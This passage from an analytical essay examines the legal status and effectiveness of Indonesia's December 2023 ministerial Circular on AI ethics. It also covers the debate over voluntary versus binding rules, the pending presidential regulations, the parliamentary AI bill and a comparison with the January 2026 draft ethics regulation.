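The sources disagree on whether a company can be penalized for going against the Circular if it breaks no other rule. ANTARA's summary of the minister's position suggests that it can, while the Legal Bureau's reasoning implies that it cannot. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners takes a position in between, saying that an operator that programs AI must have an internal ethics policy even if it has no licensing duty to write one, but that the ministry can do little under the Circular if the operator has no policy.

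The Legal Bureau has the better argument. The statutory definition of legislation, most of the scholars, and the minister's quoted words all support it. The mining case is the main evidence against it, but that case shows only that the Court once treated a circular as legislation in order to strike it down.

A court could settle this question if the ministry used Article 40A to order an operator to change its system, citing only a breach of the Circular, and the operator contested the order. The judges would then have to decide whether ignoring a nonbinding letter justified the order.

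The government could also make the question largely irrelevant by putting the values into a presidential regulation, which is included in the Article 7 ranking. Komdigi has drafted one on AI ethics. Mondaq reports that Article 11 of the draft would give ministries, institutions and businesses up to two years after the regulation takes effect to prepare for implementation.

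## Was voluntary guidance enough?

Voluntary guidance was a reasonable start in December 2023, when the ministry had nothing stronger ready. It has worked less well as a three-year policy. The government has since dealt with the most visible AI problems by other means, and the binding regulation officials promised was still waiting for the president's approval in July 2026.

### The case for starting soft

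The Legal Bureau defends the choice mainly because it was faster. Nandini explains that the ministry issued the Circular to fill a legal vacuum on AI because legislation would have taken longer, and describes soft law as a "regulatory shock absorber" that lets organisations respond to a technology that changes faster than legislators can work. A letter could give direction while officials were drafting a ministerial regulation or a higher-ranking instrument.

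The ministry signed the Circular less than four months after announcing the project, while work on a binding successor has gone on since at least January 2024.

That month, people were asking the ministry what use a circular was. Deputy minister Nezar Patria replied that it was soft regulation, which might serve as a guide and later become a basis for higher-level rules, according to VOI's *Kominfo Is Investigating The Preparation Of AI Regulations* (2024). He added that the ministry was starting to prepare a ministerial regulation on AI governance.

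Nandini and Nezar both defend an interim measure, and their arguments get weaker the longer the interim lasts. They also don't address whether the ministry could have issued a short ministerial regulation in 2023, as it had in 2021 when it required AI developers to have an ethics policy. A regulation would have taken longer than a letter, but probably not three years.

Hammam Riza, who chairs the collaborative AI body KORIKA, was cautious for a different reason. He worried that new rules would burden innovation. At an industry summit in September 2025, he said that the government should not hurry into "hard law" or new sanctions, and should first make full use of existing rules. VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations, CORIKA Asks For Sanctions Approach* (2025) notes that KORIKA played an important role in drafting the AI regulation, so his opinion probably carried more weight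 than an ordinary lobbyist's.

Hammam has a point if the new rules are as vague as the Circular, because a company could hardly know in advance whether it had "paid attention to" equality well enough to avoid a fine. But that vagueness is at least as good a reason to write clearer duties as to leave out sanctions.

Juwita (2026), in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, reported in June that American technology companies were pressuring the government. This suggests that the companies expected the new regulations to affect them, even though the ministry had described the regulations as broad principles.

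### The case for binding law

People who want binding rules disagree about what form they should take. Meutya Hafid, the communications minister, wants a presidential regulation. She told a business summit on 11 June 2026 that a country with 230 million people online must have its own AI regulations, so that someone can be held legally accountable for each product. Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026) reports that she had in mind a fairly modest text, a "broad umbrella regulation" with ten priority areas, including health, education, finance and transport. Each sector would write its own detailed rules under it.

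*Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026), a September editorial in The Jakarta Post, goes further and calls relying solely on executive orders and administrative decrees "fundamentally insufficient for a technology this consequential". That criticism applies to Meutya's presidential regulation as much as to the Circular, since the president can issue such a regulation without a vote in parliament.

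A statute would also have a practical advantage over a presidential regulation. Under Article 15 of Law No. 12 of 2011, only statutes and regional regulations can contain criminal penalties. A presidential regulation could therefore require a company to test its model for bias, but it could not make it a crime to knowingly sell a dangerous model.

Members of parliament have asked for a statute too. Dave Laksono, deputy chair of Commission I, the parliamentary committee for defence, foreign affairs and informatics, said in November 2026 that Indonesia was falling behind. Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*, reports that Laksono named Malaysia and Singapore as neighbours with more detailed rules and said Europe and the United States had gone further still. Singapore is an odd example for his case because it is best known in this field for a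 voluntary framework, which Nezar had cited in 2023 as one of the models for the Circular.

### Who has used the Circular

Wahyudi Djafar, then executive director of the human rights group ELSAM, gave one of the few civil-society assessments of the Circular. According to VOI, he welcomed it in January 2024 as a lesson in responding to AI through appropriate stages, starting with ethics, then policy and standards. His approval therefore depended partly on policy and standards following. Academic writers have been more critical. Rianthi and Kurniawan, for instance, faulted the Circular for leaving out liability and sector-specific rules.

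Parliament's research service has not described the Circular very accurately. In *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia*, a January 2026 briefing for Commission I, Budiman calls it an initial guideline for everyone involved in AI, but then writes that it obliges electronic system operators to guarantee transparency about their data management, automated decisions and risk mitigation. The Circular's transparency value does not go nearly that far. A member of parliament who relied on the briefing might think that a duty to explain automated decisions already existed in Indonesia.

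The opposite misunderstanding is also possible. The student whose questions Nandini answered thought the Circular was about AI in universities, and Nandini had to correct the title. One student is limited evidence, but this one was interested enough to write to the ministry.

It is harder to tell whether companies have followed the Circular. Nandini, Budiman and Morrison Foerster name no firm that wrote or changed an ethics policy because of it, but this is weak evidence that none did, since such policies are usually internal. The ministry is better placed to find out because it receives yearly reports from specialist AI developers. These cover data management, security and governance, so officials could check how many of the reports draw on the nine values.

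OJK, the financial regulator, has done more than any other agency to turn AI ethics into guidance for a sector. It did not need the Circular to begin, since it published its code for financial technology companies two weeks before Budi Arie signed the Circular. Its guide for banks followed on 29 April 2025, and Morrison Foerster reports that OJK describes the guide as a minimum benchmark for the sector.

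### Grok, World App and online shops

In January 2026 Komdigi temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, because people were using it to make and spread pornographic content. Budiman gives this as an example of the problems the government needs to anticipate. The Circular already addressed the problem in principle, since it asks operators to prevent acts that harm people, but it gives the ministry no power to block a service.

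That power most likely came from Kominfo's Regulation No. 5 of 2020 on private electronic system operators. The regulation forbids operators from hosting or facilitating prohibited content and allows the ministry to block those that do. It applies to online services generally, whether a person or a machine made the image.

Meutya described a similar case from 2025, when the government blocked World App for misusing public data. The app was paying people for scans of their eyes. She said officials were surprised by how many people had come forward to give their biometric information, Antara News reports.

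These cases are some of the best evidence for Hammam's view, because the government acted against two foreign technology services without a law on AI. They also show the limits of his view. In both cases the ministry stepped in after the harm had begun, and a block also stops harmless uses of a service. Officials must also notice a problem before they can respond with a block. Anyone can recognise a pornographic image, but a lending model's rejection of a whole district looks to outsiders like ordinary refusals. A block would be of little use against a faulty program that runs inside a hospital.

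The trade ministry was more precise in its electronic commerce rules, Minister of Trade Regulation No. 19 of 2026, which took effect that June. Businesses must disclose their use of AI to consumers, for example with a label, and ensure that AI-generated information is accurate and that someone is accountable for it, as Morrison Foerster explains. Platforms must also have internal AI governance and a complaints channel.

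If an online shop's chatbot tells a customer that a phone is waterproof when it is not, the shop falls short of the Circular's ethical value about credible information and also breaks a binding rule in the trade regulation. Under that regulation, the customer should also have somewhere to complain if the shop sells through a platform.

The trade ministry did not wait for Komdigi's umbrella regulation. This weakens the argument from speed a little, because a ministry can evidently make binding rules on AI before the larger framework is finished, at least within one sector.

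### The promised successor

Budi Arie called the Circular a first step in December 2023. A month later, Nezar mentioned a ministerial regulation, but by September 2025 two draft presidential regulations had replaced it, one on a national AI roadmap and one on ethics. Nandini explains that the roadmap, which covers 2026 to 2029, updates the 2020 national strategy to reflect developments such as generative AI. The ethics regulation is meant to promote responsible AI through safety and security measures. When Nandini answered, the ministry had no plan to amend the ITE Law to deal with AI.

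Komdigi first planned to release the roadmap by mid-2025, then by October. Juwita (2025), in *AI rules pushed to 2026 as govt charts next move*, reported that Meutya had moved the date again, to early 2026. The ministry had completed the draft in August and sent it to the State Secretariat, which handles the president's paperwork. The Law Ministry was checking it against other legislation. Meutya said one of the main debates had been which aspects of AI to regulate first. The government settled on ethics, safety and security.

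Early 2026 also passed without the rules being issued. The version of the ethics regulation that lawyers have analysed most closely is dated 27 January 2026. In June, Juwita reported that the ministry had submitted both drafts to the State Secretariat. The roadmap had already been there eight months earlier, so perhaps the Law Ministry's review had led to changes and a second submission. On 17 July, CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026) still described the government as preparing the rules.

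On 28 July Nezar said that the ministries had finished their joint review and that the draft was awaiting presidential approval. MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026) reports that a comprehensive AI law would come after the presidential regulation and would fit in with the PDP Law, the ITE Law and planned cybersecurity legislation.

It is unclear whether President Prabowo Subianto has signed either regulation since then. When Dave argued for an AI bill on 17 November, he said Indonesia still had no such rules. This suggests the president had not signed them by then, although Dave may have meant only that there was no statute.

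Dave made that argument while asking for the bill to be included in the National Legislation Programme (Prolegnas), which has a medium-term list of bills for 2025 to 2029 and a shorter list of priorities for each year. Putra reports that Dave would have accepted a place on either list. Commission I was still busy with bills on cybersecurity and broadcasting, and it left the legislation committee to judge how urgent the AI bill was. The committee's chair, Bob Hasan, said the bill could go on the annual list only if it already had an academic paper, the background study that accompanies a bill in Indonesia. Otherwise, he said, it belonged on the medium-term list.

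The committee approved 62 bills as priorities for 2027 on 25 November (Asmaaysi, 2026, *Prolegnas Prioritas 2027*). Parliament's full session raised the number to 64 on 8 December and approved the medium-term list, which then had 211 bills. The AI bill is one of six that parliament proposed for the medium-term list (Faisol, 2026, *DPR Setuju 64 RUU Masuk Dalam Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, Siap Dibahas*).

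News reports conflict on whether the AI bill is also a priority for 2027. The Liputan6 headline *64 RUU Masuk Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, dari AI sampai Pemilu* (2026) lists AI among the 64 priority bills, but Faisol does not include it among the priority bills he attributes to Commission I. If the bill is only on the medium-term list, parliament could leave it until 2029 without missing a deadline.

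### What the draft ethics regulation would change

The table compares the Circular with the draft of 27 January 2026, as described on Mondaq. Some details come from Fitrianggraeni and Putri of the Jakarta law firm Anggraeni and Partners, who cite a 2025 version.

| Point | The Circular | The draft regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | AI programming businesses, and public and private electronic system operators | Ministries and agencies, data providers, AI developers, system providers and operators, and users |
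| Levels of risk | None | Unacceptable, high and low |
| Checks on a company's own systems | Attention to risk management | Self-assessment of bias, accountability, privacy and social risks |
| Complaints | No procedure | A ministry or agency can receive a complaint and forward it to the company |
| Oversight | "The government", with no ministry named | Regular reports by ministries on their own sectors, and a shared monitoring system |
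| Sanctions | None of its own | No full sanctions regime |

The draft classifies people by what they do with AI, which is clearer than the Circular's mix of a business code and a broad category of online operators. A private hospital that buys a tool for sorting patients may fall outside the Circular, but the draft would probably cover it. The tool would count as high-risk because it uses health data and can significantly affect patients' health.

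Unacceptable uses are those that threaten users' safety and human rights. The draft's appendix gives two examples: real-time face recognition that monitors people in public spaces without a legal basis, and social scoring that decides who can use certain services or facilities. Low-risk examples include a chatbot that gives a public office's opening hours. These examples would help companies more than anything in the Circular does. But the phrase "without a legal basis" leaves room for the state to authorise face recognition by law. Article 10 also exempts strategic and sensitive uses in national defence and security, as well as non-commercial testing and research, from monitoring and evaluation.

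Lawyers already disagree about how strict the duties are, as they did about the Circular. Fitrianggraeni and Putri write that self-assessment is mandatory and that companies must periodically report the results to the relevant ministry, using questionnaires. According to Mondaq, Article 9 requires ministries, institutions and sector actors to monitor and evaluate AI ethics, but says they "may" do so through self-assessment and other methods. If Mondaq is right, a company could argue that it had chosen a different method.

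The draft would be a modest improvement for the market trader whom the lending app rejected. The app would be high-risk because it uses personal financial data and affects access to finance. A self-assessment might show that the model was penalising everyone in her district. She could also complain to a ministry, which could pass the complaint to the lender for follow-up. But Mondaq mentions no power to make the lender reconsider her application or to fine it for refusing.

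Unlike the Circular, a presidential regulation would still bind companies. But binding duties without penalties may not change much, particularly at first. If Prabowo signed the draft at the end of 2026, the two-year preparation period could last until the end of 2028, five years after the Circular.

The draft would probably not revoke the Circular. Neither Mondaq nor Fitrianggraeni and Putri mention a revocation clause, and Fitrianggraeni and Putri describe the draft as a way to "strengthen and formalize" the Circular's values. Without such a clause in the final version, the Circular would remain in effect until the ministry withdrew it, although companies would have little reason to consult it once they had a binding text.
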